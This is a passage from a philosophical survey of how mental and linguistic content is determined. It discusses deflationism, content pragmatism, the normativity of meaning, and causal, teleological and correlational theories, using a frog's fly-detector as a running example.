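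So the later Field can keep physicalism and the word "refers" while dropping his old demand for a physical explanation of reference. A term can be worth keeping as a logical device even if it plays no part in causal explanations. The analogy with valence then fails, because valence does play a part in such explanations. Moore (2022), in *Metasemantics, Moderate Inflationism, and Correspondence Truth*, adds that opinion changed partly for a historical reason: deflationism became more attractive because of the obstacles philosophers met when they tried to reduce reference to causal, informational or teleological relations.

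Moore argues that deflationists gave up more than they needed to. We can agree with Field (1972) that the truth of sentences depends on what their words stand for, without expecting to reduce reference to anything more basic. Moore combines this order of explanation with a non-reductive account that allows several relations to support reference. If the combination is coherent, failed reductions are not enough to establish deflationism.

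Deflationism also has trouble with words that the speaker does not use herself. Field once complained that a list of names and bearers would give the wrong result if people had used "Germany" to denote France. His later notion of truth has a similar feature, since it applies to words as the speaker actually understands them. Field accepted this and used translation to handle cases of changed use. We would translate those people's word "Germany" as "France" and assess what they said accordingly. But the frog's state D would need a translation too, and an observer's deflationism about her own words doesn't help her choose between "fly" and "small dark moving thing". She can look for facts about the frog that make one translation correct, which means looking for a determination principle, or she can let the choice depend on her purposes.

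### Content as an explanatory gloss

Content pragmatists think that purposes do settle such choices, at least in science. The view's main proponent is Frances Egan. Researchers who study vision assign contents to internal states all the time, even though no naturalistic theory of content has won general acceptance. In an exchange with Neander, in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, Egan explains this by proposing that scientists choose contents that suit the capacity they want to explain. A signal in the visual system carries a lot of information, and a theorist of vision selects the part that matters for vision and describes it in a way that helps her follow the processing. The content belongs to what Egan calls a gloss on the theory, and the theory remains scientifically respectable because it doesn't depend on the content. She has since defended a deflationary account in her book *Deflating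 Mental Representation* (2025).

Neander tests the view on toads, which hunt things that are roughly the right size, longer than they are wide, and moving lengthwise. Such a target causes rapid firing in a layer of cells in the toad's midbrain. If a strip of cardboard moved lengthwise past the toad causes this firing, the toad misrepresents the cardboard if the firing stands for food, but not if it stands for something worm-like. Neander thinks that on the most plausible version of pragmatism, the right content depends on what we are explaining. "Prey" suits an account of the toad's place in its ecosystem, "food" an account of why the response is adaptive, and "worm-like" an account of the toad's vision.

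She does not give these purposes equal weight, because it matters which content we assign only when we are explaining what the toad can perceive or do. An ecologist needs the concept of prey to describe what toads prey on, but the toad doesn't need it. A biologist can likewise explain how toads get fed by saying that they recognise worm-like things, many of which are edible, without supposing that they represent food as food. Even when we are interested in different abilities, the contents we assign need not compete. The same firing may both carry information about where the target is and direct the toad to turn towards it. This gives the firing a richer content, and the toad could be right about what is there but wrong about where it is.

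Neander's main argument is that content pragmatism is not a stable alternative to three older positions: dualism, on which content is a fundamental part of reality; eliminativism, on which there is no content and science should stop assigning it; and naturalism, on which content is real and derives from other facts. Pragmatists say that researchers' aims make some contents more appropriate than others. But an aim is itself a state with content, since aiming to explain vision is different from aiming to explain recessions. If pragmatists treat the content of aims as basic, they are close to dualism. If they find some other account of aims, they must say whether science will always have a use for content. If it won't, they are eliminativists who accept content only for now. If it will, even when all the evidence is in, it is hard to see why content isn't real. Two methods of explanation may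 turn out to be equally good, with "food" the best content for the toad's state on one and "worm-like" on the other. Neander would conclude that the state really has each content relative to the corresponding method, and a naturalist could accept that.

Egan replies that she is describing how cognitive scientists assign content, not offering a theory of what content really is, and that she is agnostic about whether naturalistic theories will succeed. On her account, content isn't basic, because its role is to help theorists, but it won't disappear either, because we will go on seeing ourselves as creatures who solve problems and make mistakes. This answers Neander's charge of instability, but it also reduces the threat to determination theories. As Neander replies, an account of scientific practice doesn't compete with dualism or naturalism about what people think. A researcher's aims can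 help fix the content of a toad's state, much as people's conventions fix the reading of a thermometer, provided that something else gives those aims their content.

Daniel Dennett extends the idea to people. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argues that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as rational and working out what it ought to believe and want. One of his examples is a drinks machine built to accept American quarters and later moved to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. Whether this is a mistake depends on the job the machine's owners have given it, not on anything inside it. Dennett thinks that the contents of our own states are no more intrinsic than the machine's, and that we owe ours to natural selection. But natural selection has no literal aims, so if it fixes contents, we need a principle that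 maps histories of selection to contents. If the result still depends on how somebody interprets those histories, Neander's question arises again for the interpreter's own thoughts.

### What is still owed

Critics of determination theories may be rejecting any of three demands: that content be reduced to non-semantic facts, that one rule cover every representation, or that there be some explanation of why each representation has the content it has. Horwich rejects only the demand for one rule. He is right that the rule need not be a relation between words and the things they are true of, but he has not shown that no other kind of rule exists. The demand may also be more flexible than he assumes. In her exchange on pluralism about content, Neander agrees that different kinds of representation may get their contents in different ways, but she still expects a unified theory to explain which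 way applies when.

On Field's later view, a speaker does not need a reduction of reference, at least for the words she understands. She still has to explain in ordinary causal terms why people's reports are reliable, and she needs a reason to translate a foreign word or a frog's state one way rather than another. If that reason is a fact about the frog, she has to resume the search for a rule. If it is her own purpose, the explanation of D's content has to include that purpose.

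Egan's account is also subject to this last demand. A scientist who assigns "worm-like" to the toad's state should be able to say why that content suits an explanation of vision better than "food" does, even if her reasons are partly practical. Since Egan restricts her account to cognitive science, she leaves open whether the scientist's own thoughts need a reduction or a uniform rule. Only someone who takes content as basic can decline to explain individual assignments, and she has to answer Horwich's argument about how meaning could then affect what people say.

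## Whether correctness is a norm, and what that adds to the demand

Suppose a speaker means addition by "+" and a friend asks her for 68 + 57. A dispositional theory identifies what she means with how she tends to use the sign, so it predicts that she will answer 125. Kripke objected that she may be tired and answer something else, but if she means addition, 125 is what she should answer. He wrote that "the relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive". Boghossian, in *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, observes that philosophers have argued ever since about what this remark means and whether it is true.

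A determination theory must explain why "green" is correct of some things and not others. If Kripke is right, it must also explain why speakers ought to use the word one way rather than another. Many philosophers doubt that causes, dispositions or history could explain an "ought".

### Error without obligation

Kripke's clearest argument uses an invented sign. Suppose a speaker means nothing by an asterisk written between two numbers. If determinism is true, there is still some answer she would give when asked about any two numbers, just as there is with "+". But only her answers about "+" can be right or wrong. Liebesman, in *The Normativity of Meaning*, points out that determinism doesn't guarantee an answer, since she might be disposed to give none. He suggests a better case, in which a tic makes her use the asterisk exactly as she uses "+". The argument then runs:

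1. If the dispositional theory is true, a speaker's dispositions entail what she means.
2. What she means entails facts about how she ought to answer.
3. She has the same dispositions with the asterisk as with "+", but there is no way she ought to answer questions about the asterisk.

Therefore the dispositional theory is false.

This is more explicit than anything in Kripke. According to *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning*, neither he nor his followers ever set out the argument in full. Liebesman isn't persuaded by it. A dispositionalist could deny that a tic is a disposition to use a sign, or reply that the two signs differ once we count all the speaker's dispositions. The case also doesn't seem to depend on the word "ought". The answers the tic produces are neither correct nor incorrect, and a theory that treated them as sums would be mistaken even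 if correctness obliged nobody to do anything.

Kripke's complaint that people are disposed to make mistakes doesn't depend on correctness being a norm either. Suppose a speaker who means green by "green" applies the word to a blue tile under a yellow lamp. If her word were true of whatever she is disposed to apply it to, it would be true of that tile, and she would have made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates this problem of error from the question of normativity. A theory with this problem puts the tile in the wrong class whether or not anyone ought to describe tiles correctly.

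Boghossian's 1989 condition of adequacy requires that we be able to read off from whatever gives "green" its meaning that the word is correct of six tiles and incorrect of four. The crude dispositional theory fails because it gives the wrong list of tiles. Boghossian now says he used "normativity of meaning" to mean only that words have conditions of correct use. The dispute is over whether any obligation follows from their having such conditions.

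### From "correct" to "ought"

Glüer and Wikforss, who oppose normativism, call the most direct route to an obligation the simple argument:

1. If "green" means green for a speaker, it is correct for her to apply the word to a thing if and only if the thing is green.
2. What it is correct for her to do is what she ought to do.

Therefore, if "green" means green for a speaker, she ought to apply it to a thing if and only if the thing is green.

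To apply a word, in this sense, is to predicate it of something. The speaker does this when she asserts that a tile is green, but not when she asks whether it is. Both sides accept the first premise, but the conclusion is ambiguous because "ought" may govern the whole sentence or only part of it.

On the narrow reading, the obligation covers only the act of applying the word, so each green thing creates an obligation to call it green. The speaker at the table therefore failed in two obligations by leaving two green tiles unmentioned. She would also have to call every green leaf outside the room green, which no one could do, and this conflicts with the widely accepted principle that people ought to do only what they can. The narrow reading also misses her one real mistake, which was calling the blue tile green. It implies that she had no obligation to call that tile green, but not that she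 had an obligation to avoid doing so.

On the intermediate reading, if she means green by "green", she ought to make her applications match the facts. What she said about the blue tile does violate this requirement, but so do her two silences, and she still can't meet it for every leaf in the world.

On the wide reading, "ought" governs the whole conditional, including the part about meaning, so a speaker ought either to make her applications match the facts or not to mean green by "green". Some normativists prefer this reading because she can comply by changing what she means, which is in her power. But since she can't name every green thing, changing what she means is the only way she can comply. The same would be true of any other word that applies to more things than she can mention. It would be strange if speakers could comply with the norms for such words only by changing what they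 mean by them.

A weaker principle doesn't require a speaker to apply "green" to every green thing. Daniel Whiting once proposed that a speaker ought to apply "green" to a thing only if it is green. Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi objected that, when a tile is blue, this implies only that she has no obligation to call it green, so she might still be permitted to. Whiting later replaced "ought" with "may", so that she may apply "green" to a thing if and only if it is green. As we would expect, she then breaks no rule by staying silent about a tile, but does break one by calling the blue tile green.

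A speaker may need to call a blue door green to protect someone hiding behind it, which casts doubt on the claim that she may never misapply the word. Whiting replies that semantic obligations are only prima facie, so weightier ones can override them. Hattiangadi objects that a speaker has no obligation to apply "green" correctly if neither she nor her audience cares whether she tells the truth, yet a mere lack of interest can't override a real prima facie obligation. Whiting thinks the speaker still commits a violation, though not a serious one. Claudine Verheggen doubts that we have any semantic reason to criticise such a speaker, who chooses the false word because of what it means.

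Even if the permission holds, it may not come from meaning alone. Liebesman notes that to derive it we may also need a principle about communication, such as that one ought to assert only what is true. He cites Hattiangadi's comparison with the weather. When it rains, someone who wants to stay dry ought to carry an umbrella, but a theory of rain doesn't have to explain why.

### Correctness as a way of sorting cases

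Hattiangadi, Glüer, Wikforss and other critics reject the second premise. They think "correct" in the first premise only sorts applications of a word into two classes, such as the true and the false. Calling the speaker's remark about the blue tile incorrect puts it in the second class. We need a further reason to think she has done something she ought not to have done.

Whiting argues that "correct" has the same meaning here as in moral assessments. If Sophie behaved correctly when she returned a lost wallet, and correctly applied "red" to a red object, it seems to follow that she behaved correctly twice. Liebesman thinks this shows that the word picks out the same property in both cases. But he adds that correctness might be a general property with normative and non-normative varieties. Old-fashioned grammarians consider it incorrect to end a sentence with a preposition, and we can understand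 their standard without supposing that anyone ought to follow it. Whiting replies that ending a sentence this way isn't incorrect.

Normativists also appeal to Gideon Rosen's distinction between correctness and the feature that makes something correct. Playing the right notes makes a performance of the *Moonlight Sonata* correct, but to call it correct is to add that it has the feature that makes such performances correct. So even if the relation between "green" and green things isn't normative, the correctness of applying the word to them might be. Glüer and Wikforss reply that the normative and non-normative notions of correctness would sort the tiles in the same way. The burden therefore seems to be on the normativist to show that a theory of meaning can use the normative notion for something the non-normative one can't do.

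The case for a norm may be stronger for belief than for linguistic meaning. Boghossian (2003), in *The Normativity of Content*, concedes that what a speaker's words mean doesn't settle what she ought to say, because she can knowingly assert a falsehood. But he holds that anyone, whatever they want or decide, ought to believe that Mallory reached the summit of Everest only if Mallory did. He doesn't accept that we ought to believe every truth, since nobody could. Even a permission to believe each truth raises a problem. If a fact is normative whenever it implies a permission, then Mallory's reaching the summit is normative too, because it implies that we may believe it. Boghossian therefore proposes a stricter test, on which a claim is normative only if nobody could understand it without understanding that an "ought" follows. We can understand what it is to climb a mountain without the concept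 of obligation, but he thinks we can't understand belief without it.

Papineau, in *Normativity and Judgement*, denies that there is always a reason to seek the truth. In one example, an elderly man avoids evidence about his chances of developing cancer because it would upset him. Avoiding evidence would be a bad way to find the truth if he wanted it, but he doesn't, and Papineau can't see that he is doing anything wrong. In Papineau's view, truth is a descriptive property, like the speed of a car. People ought to tune their cars if they want them to go fast, and they ought to reason reliably if they want true beliefs or have a moral reason to hold them. He admits that the example won't persuade someone who believes in a special norm of judgement, but he finds it hard to understand why such a norm should move anybody else.

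Even if we accept Boghossian's norm, it might come from belief rather than from content. Someone who wants Gore to be president, or merely entertains the thought that he will be, is in a state with content, but has no duty to be in that state only if the content is true. Boghossian recognises this problem and replies that content would still be normative if we could understand it only through belief. He argues that we can't understand desire without belief, because people want only what they don't already believe they have. Critics point to evidence that children acquire the concept of desire before the concept of belief. Boghossian leaves the case of merely entertaining a thought unresolved.

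Green, in *Rules of Belief and the Normativity of Intentional Content*, replies that the norm comes from both judgement and content. A pawn is partly defined by the moves players make with it, so pawns can't exist without the rules of chess. Green thinks that contents are similarly defined by their role in judgement, so anyone who has a concept is subject to the rules for judging with it. His argument explains how a norm of judgement could also be a norm of content. But he and the critics he is answering all assume that judgement has such norms, so the argument doesn't help against Papineau.

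### Norms that follow from content and norms that determine it

In all these arguments, the norm is supposed to follow from a content that a word or thought already has. If a word means green, then something follows about what its users ought to do. Other normativists reverse the order of explanation. They hold that a word means green because of prior rules for using it. This is a much bigger change for a determination theory, because it makes norms part of the base facts that determine content, rather than a result of the content that the theory explains.

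Glüer and Wikforss argue that accounts on which rules determine meaning lead either to a regress or to an empty notion of a rule. These accounts have some appeal because the link between the sound of "green" and the colour is arbitrary, so it is natural to think that a convention established it. Rules also seem to leave room for error, since people can break them.

Suppose a thinker's belief that a tile is green gets its content from a rule about when to form such beliefs. To be guided by the rule, she apparently needs some state, such as an intention to comply, that explains why she does what it requires. If a second rule determines the content of that state, she needs another state to follow the second rule, which starts a regress. If she can instead follow the rule without any such state, we need to know how her behaviour differs from behaviour that merely happens to fit the rule. Quine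 warned that talk of rules explains nothing unless we can draw this distinction.

The abstract of *Rules Regresses* describes the situation as slightly more complicated than this dilemma suggests. One complication is that a rule can apply to people who aren't following it. An ice hockey player who deliberately spears an opponent is still subject to the rule against spearing, which is why the referee penalises him. Laws apply even to citizens who don't accept them. If rules for belief also apply independently of anyone's attitudes, the regress doesn't start. But laws are made by legislators, whose intentions already have content. Rules that are supposed to determine all content need another source, such as biological function, or we have to accept them as basic.

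The determination principle itself could also be normative. Donald Davidson held that the right interpretation of a speaker makes her largely rational and her beliefs largely true. She doesn't have to know or follow this principle, so it causes no regress. Some critics deny that it is normative, because it determines what people think and not what they should think. Liebesman replies that rationality gives people reasons to act in other contexts, so anyone who doubts that naturalists can explain norms should have the same doubt about a theory that uses rationality, even one that doesn't use it to guide anyone.

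### Gibbard and Ginsborg

Gibbard, who has developed one of the most detailed versions of normativism, accepts both a weak thesis and a strong one. The weak thesis is that claims about meaning imply claims about what people ought to do, without further normative assumptions. The strong thesis adds that we can define meaning completely by combining normative and naturalistic concepts.

Gibbard's example is the word "nothing". One ought not to believe both that snow is white and that nothing is white. He has in mind an ideal "ought" that ignores practical consequences, so it applies even if an evil demon threatens to destroy the world unless we believe both. He thinks that this prohibition follows from the meaning of "nothing", and that we can explain why it does if the word's meaning is partly a matter of such prohibitions.

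Boghossian objects that the prohibition concerns beliefs, without mentioning any words. We can explain it by a norm on belief, such as the norm that people ought to believe what they have undefeated evidence for, since we have undefeated evidence that the two claims can't both be true. To connect belief with language, Gibbard suggests that believing something often amounts to accepting a sentence of one's own language. But infants and animals have beliefs without language. Boghossian adds that adults form many beliefs just by looking around, without accepting any English sentences.

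Even if Gibbard is right, his view has limited consequences for determination theories. He distinguishes the concept of meaning from the property it picks out, and holds that only the concept is normative. The property may be entirely natural. So we can accept his view and still ask which natural property makes a word mean green, and that property won't contain an "ought" that needs explaining.

Hannah Ginsborg gives norms a different role. A parrot might say "green" whenever it sees a green tile, as reliably as a child does. According to Ginsborg, the child differs from the parrot because she takes what she says to be appropriate. This attitude is primitive, in that the child can have it before she grasps any rule, concept or meaning. On Ginsborg's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a speaker means something particular by a word when she is disposed to use it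 in a certain way and to regard those uses as appropriate. Her disposition to use the word determines which meaning it has, and her attitude explains why she means anything by it at all.

Because the attitude doesn't guide her, this account avoids the regress of rules. It also allows for some mistakes, since a speaker may on occasion say something that she isn't disposed to say or to regard as appropriate. But suppose the child is regularly disposed to call blue tiles green under a yellow lamp and regards this as appropriate. She then seems to meet both conditions, which would make her word true of the blue tiles. Olivia Sultanescu similarly objects that the correctness of a use should not depend on the speaker's own perspective on it, as it does on Ginsborg's account. Alexander Miller doubts that we can make sense of the attitude unless the child already takes the word to have a meaning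 or a standard of correctness. Ginsborg may have identified something that speakers have and parrots lack, but she relies on dispositions to determine what a word is true of, so she still faces the problem of error.

### What a determination theory has to explain

Even if correctness only sorts cases, the theory must sort them correctly, including cases that nobody has met, and must allow a representation to keep its content when something goes wrong. These requirements already exclude a theory on which "green" is true of the blue tile under the lamp, or on which the frog's detector state D stands for flies or pellets when it stands only for flies. If D stands for flies, the frog made five mistakes, and we can count them without supposing that it ought to have done better. Papineau makes a similar point. Animals and young children seem to have beliefs even though they don't observe any norms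 of judgement, and a theory that explains content without norms has no difficulty with this.

If an "ought" follows from content, what more a determination theory must explain depends on how it follows. It may follow only with a further principle, such as that one ought to assert only truths or that true beliefs are valuable. A theory of assertion or of value would then have to explain that principle. But if content implies an "ought" by itself, base facts that are sufficient for content must also be sufficient for the "ought". Kripke thought that facts about dispositions could not meet this requirement.

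Hattiangadi offers an argument that would extend his conclusion to other natural facts. She adapts G. E. Moore's open question argument. Moore argued that no natural description means the same as "good", because we can always ask whether things that fit the description are good. Liebesman replies that this shows at most that two concepts differ, not that normative facts are separate from natural ones. The concepts of water and H₂O also differ, even though water and H₂O are the same substance.

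Boghossian now takes a position between the two sides. He thinks that semantic correctness is normative because it involves a standard, but that a standard need not imply that anyone ought to do anything. For example, there is a correct way to fold a folding bike. Likewise, a false belief is defective even when a person ought to hold it because of misleading evidence. He denies that this kind of normativity refutes dispositional theories, because a dispositionalist might explain the standard by comparing what a speaker actually says with what she would say in ideal conditions. It is unclear whether anyone can specify those conditions, which is the problem of error again.

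If norms determine content, they are among the base facts, and the theory must either explain them or accept them as basic. Robert Brandom accepts them as basic. He explains meaning through norms implicit in people's practices, and those norms through further norms. His theory could still be a determination theory, but it wouldn't reduce content to facts that are neither semantic nor normative. Rejecting norms of meaning doesn't guarantee such a reduction either. Glüer and Wikforss, who reject them, point out that the connection between "green" and green things might belong with what Gottlob Frege called the laws of truth, which they take to be neither instructions for thinkers nor regularities in thinkers' psychology.

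Boghossian thinks the hardest problem about meaning is how understanding a word can justify using it, which both sides have tended to confuse with normativity. When someone sees a green tile and says "That is green", her understanding of the word seems to justify her choice of it. That doesn't make understanding normative, since perception also justifies beliefs, and we can understand what perception is without any concept of obligation. Dispositions don't seem to provide a justification, because being disposed to do something doesn't make it reasonable. Appealing to ideal conditions doesn't help either, since the speaker needs a reason she is aware of, and she usually has no idea what the ideal conditions are. Boghossian suggests that her understanding gives her an intuition that the word applies, though he admits that this is only a hint of an answer. The problem arises for speakers because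 they use words for reasons. The frog has no reason for being in state D, so a theory of D's content doesn't have to provide one.

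## How the main theories derive correctness conditions

Some determination theories imply that the frog's 5 snaps at pellets were mistakes and others imply that they weren't, although their proponents agree about how frogs behave. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, the physiological study behind the philosophers' example, reports that a frog will starve among food that isn't moving, and that any small moving object can fool it. The word "fool" implies that the frog has made a mistake, which is false on some of the theories.

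### Causes and correlations

On the crudest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. This theory faces the disjunction problem, which got its name from Jerry Fodor's work in 1984. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Joan takes a small fox for a cat, and the theory implies that she has correctly represented a cat or small fox. According to the same encyclopedia's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, causal theories differ mainly in their proposals for separating the causes that determine content from the rest.

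Fred Dretske started from indication, a strict kind of correlation. An occurrence of a state R indicates a condition C only if C obtains and the probability of C given R is 1, assuming certain background conditions. Over the summer, the frog's detector state D indicated small dark moving things, since P(small dark moving thing | D) was 1, but not flies, since P(fly | D) was only 0.95. We could raise P(fly | D) to 1 by making the absence of pellets a background condition, but we would need to justify that condition without assuming that D stands for flies.

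Indication isn't enough for representation, because a state can't indicate C when C is absent, and so can't indicate C mistakenly. In one proposal, Dretske held that a symbol's content is what the subject learned to use it for, so mistakes become possible after the learning ends. Fodor objected that a child who learned a symbol from dogs alone would also have produced it if someone had shown her a fox on the last day of training, so she may have learned "dog or fox". We can't reply that her teacher meant her to learn "dog", because the teacher's intention also has a content that needs explaining.

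In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, which allows for misrepresentation because things can fail to perform their functions. He discussed marine bacteria whose internal magnets guide them down to the low-oxygen sediment where they can live. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may swim up and die. This is a misrepresentation if the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free conditions, but not if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Natural selection seems to have favoured indicating both, because the bacteria find the sediment by following the field.

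The frog raises the same difficulty because it detects a fly through reflected light and a pattern on its retina. Dretske suggested that a creature can determinately represent a thing only if it can learn indefinitely many new ways of detecting it, since no fixed list of lights, sounds and smells would then cover them all. On this proposal, D has no determinate content if it is innate and the frog has only one way of detecting flies. Many other innate perceptual states would also lack determinate content, and Dretske later seems to have dropped the requirement.

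Fodor's own solution concerns how causal laws depend on one another. Foxes sometimes cause the symbol for dogs, but they do so only because dogs cause it, whereas dogs would go on causing it even if foxes stopped. Let L(Y) be the claim that it is a law that Ys cause a symbol S. Then S means X if:

1. L(X) holds.
2. For every other kind of thing Y that actually causes S, L(Y) would fail if L(X) failed, but L(X) need not fail if L(Y) failed.
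3. The dependence in condition 2 holds at a single time, and is not a matter of which law came first.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation doesn't mean food.

These conditions can be applied to D. If all flies turned white and stopped triggering D, pellets would still trigger it, so the law about pellets doesn't depend on the law about flies. But if small dark moving things in general stopped triggering D, neither flies nor pellets would trigger it. Both laws therefore depend on the law about small dark moving things, which would still hold if flies or pellets changed colour. On this reasoning, D stands for small dark moving things, and the frog made no mistakes.

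Unfortunately, the same reasoning extends to images on the retina. Small dark moving things trigger D by producing a certain retinal image. If such images stopped triggering D, the things would stop triggering it too, but the images could still trigger D if the things changed their appearance and no longer produced them. So D seems to stand for an image on the retina. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection for a symbol that dogs can cause through only one kind of sensory image, which it admits is unrealistic. People recognise dogs by many looks and sounds, but then there may be no single law on which all the others depend, in which case the conditions give the symbol no meaning.

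Critics also complain that the asymmetry itself needs explaining. The occurrence of S in a brain is a neurochemical event, which a drug or an electrode could presumably cause whether or not dogs could. Critics therefore ask why foxes should be able to cause it only because dogs can. Answering that S means dog and that people mistake foxes for dogs would be circular, because the theory is supposed to explain meaning by the asymmetry.

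We explained an asymmetry in the frog's case without mentioning meaning, by describing how flies and pellets affect the frog's eye. But that kind of explanation leads from objects to their appearance and then to the retina, whereas Fodor needs one that picks out dogs themselves. An account of how people keep track of dogs through changes in appearance might provide it, but the account could not assume that people are thinking about dogs.

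Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999), which applies only to symbols for natural kinds, avoids these questions by counting. A symbol means the kind that triggers it in the largest share of the thinker's meetings with members of that kind. If one kind triggers the symbol on 4 of 6 meetings, a second on 3 of 3 and a third on 1 of 4, the symbol means the second, even though the first caused it most often. The frog example shows a risk in this method. Suppose 95 of the 120 flies that crossed the frog's view triggered D (about 79 per cent), while the pellets were seeds of one species and all 5 triggered it (100 per cent). If that species is a natural kind, D stands for the seeds, and the frog was wrong whenever it caught a fly.

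### Functions

Teleological theories appeal to functions to explain how a representation can keep its content when something goes wrong. A part can have a function it can't perform, as when a heart that can't pump blood still has the function of pumping it. On most of these theories, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of the same type did that led natural selection to preserve them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proponents of these theories don't think a function by itself implies any "ought", so they can explain error without deciding whether correctness is a norm.

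In Ruth Millikan's theory, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. For example, when a beaver splashes its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive for cover. The splash means danger at that time and place because, on the past occasions when diving helped beavers survive, the splashes had to correspond to such danger for diving to help in the usual way. The same rule covers new splashes, so a splash at a different place means danger there. A more complicated rule maps the length and direction of a honeybee's dance to the distance and direction of nectar.

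The frog's visual system produces D, and the mechanism that moves the tongue consumes it. The consumer's function is to feed the frog, and it fed the frog's ancestors when D coincided with food. So D means that frog food is present, and the frog made 5 mistakes. The theory would give the same result if D had coincided with food only 30 times in 100, as long as that was often enough to make snapping worthwhile. The theory also avoids Dretske's problem with nearer causes, because neither light nor an image on the retina can feed a frog.

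But the ancestors also needed oxygen, and eating a fly did them no good if it was infected or a hungry crow was standing by. Frogs need oxygen all the time, so Millikan's interpreters exclude it by limiting D's content to conditions specific to D. Infection and crows are harder to exclude, and Karen Neander argued that Millikan's theory gives D a content like "food that is not infected, when no crow is standing by". Millikan replies that the visual system couldn't have the function of detecting anything so specific, because nothing that reaches the eye carries that information. This reply may not be enough. A small dark moving shape is evidence of food because most such shapes are edible, and if most flies are healthy, it is also evidence of healthy food.

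Neander herself starts from what the producer responds to, where responding to something means that it causes a reaction. Leaving aside a further requirement of similarity, a perceptual state R represents C, and not something nearer in the causal chain, if:

1. Selection favoured the system for producing R in response to Cs.
2. If selection also favoured it for producing R in response to the nearer thing, that was because responding to the nearer thing was a means of responding to Cs, and not vice versa.

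Selection can't have favoured the frog's visual system for responding to nutritional value, because the system has never been causally sensitive to it. The system does respond to size, darkness and movement, and it responds to light as a means of doing so. So D represents a small dark moving thing, and responding to the pellets was not an error. D would still be in error if something large and looming triggered it. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

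*Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, a review of Neander's book, describes an argument for this verdict that doesn't depend on her theory of functions. The argument relies on two principles about vision in toads. The first is that perceptual representations must normally be causally sensitive to what they represent, and the second is that later processing must extract visual content from the retinas. Millikan rejects the first principle. She points out that nutritional value is invisible, so if representations had to be caused by what they represent, no tortoise could see anything as food.

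Paul Pietroski tries to settle the issue with a story about creatures called the kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory the state represents that a place is free of snorf, but on Neander's it represents red. Pietroski thinks red is obviously right, since a kimu would join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them. Carolyn Price replies that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. But this supports Millikan only if contents must give creatures good reasons for what they do, and a theory of how vision works may not require that.

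The disagreement arises because selection favours a mechanism for a series of effects. D's mechanism responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them and so feed itself and reproduce. Nicholas Agar includes several of the relevant properties in the content, which gives "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez chooses the natural kind that explains why those properties so often occur together, which gives something like "fly". All four proposals count D as correct when an ordinary fly triggers it, but they differ on other cases.

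| Content of D | Proposed by | Inedible pellet | Small, dark, moving, edible beetle | Pale edible worm that triggers D in a damaged frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frog food | Millikan | incorrect | correct | correct |
| small dark moving thing | Neander | correct | correct | incorrect |
| small dark moving frog food | Agar | incorrect | correct | incorrect |
| fly | Martínez | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |

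No two rows match, so these are four different correctness conditions. Karl Bergman suggests that we needn't choose among these contents. He thinks the indeterminacy in the frog's case is mild, like vagueness, and gives us no reason to expect similar indeterminacy in human thought. This would also explain why philosophers have argued about the frog for so long.

### A creature without a history

If functions come from history, a creature without a history has no functions. In 1987 Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles produces an exact physical duplicate of him, called Swampman, whom his friends can't tell apart from him. On standard teleological theories, Swampman has no beliefs, desires or perceptions. In a frog formed the same way, state D would still occur when a fly went past, and the frog would catch the fly. But D would not represent anything, so the frog would not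 be making a mistake if it snapped at a pellet.

This result is consistent with supervenience, because Davidson and Swampman have different histories and the base facts include history. The objection is that the result is very hard to believe, especially if consciousness depends only on what is happening inside a creature at the time. In that case, Swampman would have a sensation of red when he looked at a tomato, so it would presumably seem to him that something was red, and that looks like a state with content.

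Millikan and Neander reply that a theory of what content really is can overturn intuitions. Water without H₂O is impossible because water is H₂O, though in 1700 it was natural to think otherwise. They think a Swampman with thoughts is impossible in the same way. Papineau makes the weaker claim that content depends on selection in the actual world, which leaves open whether a merely possible Swampman could have thoughts. Peter Schulte objects that this claim is incompatible with reducing content to selection, since it is hard to see how content could consist in selection if it could exist without selection.

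Bence Nanay changes the base facts instead. On his view, roughly, a trait has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, regardless of the trait's history. The swamp frog's D could then have content from the start. Other philosophers have heavily criticised this account, but it shows that the swampman objection applies only to teleological theories that derive functions from history.

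### Correlations that explain success

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, combines correlation with function, giving each a separate role. He begins with a system's "task functions", which are outcomes that the system produces robustly, in response to various inputs and in various conditions, and that some process has stabilised. The process may be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival. Human design can also supply task functions. The frog catches flies that appear in many places, and catching them kept its ancestors alive, so catching flies is arguably one of its task functions.

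A system's internal states correlate with many things. On Shea's principle, a state represents the condition whose correlation with it directly explains how the system performs its task functions. In his example, a toy machine moves along a line to reach a power source, and one of its internal states correlates with both its position and the light intensity. Light intensity helps explain the machine's success only because it correlates with position, so the state represents position.

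Shea adds a test, which he treats as fallible evidence about content, not as a definition. We ask which correlation would most improve the system's performance if it were stronger, and most harm it if it were weaker. Suppose the frog catches every fly it snaps at. If D's correlation with flies rose from 95 to 100 per cent, the frog would get 5 more meals from every 100 snaps, and if it fell to 80 per cent, the frog would lose 15. D's correlation with small dark moving things is already perfect, so it can't improve, and it could weaken without the frog losing any meals, as long as flies were still there 95 times in 100. The test therefore favours "fly" as D's content, which makes the 5 snaps at pellets errors.

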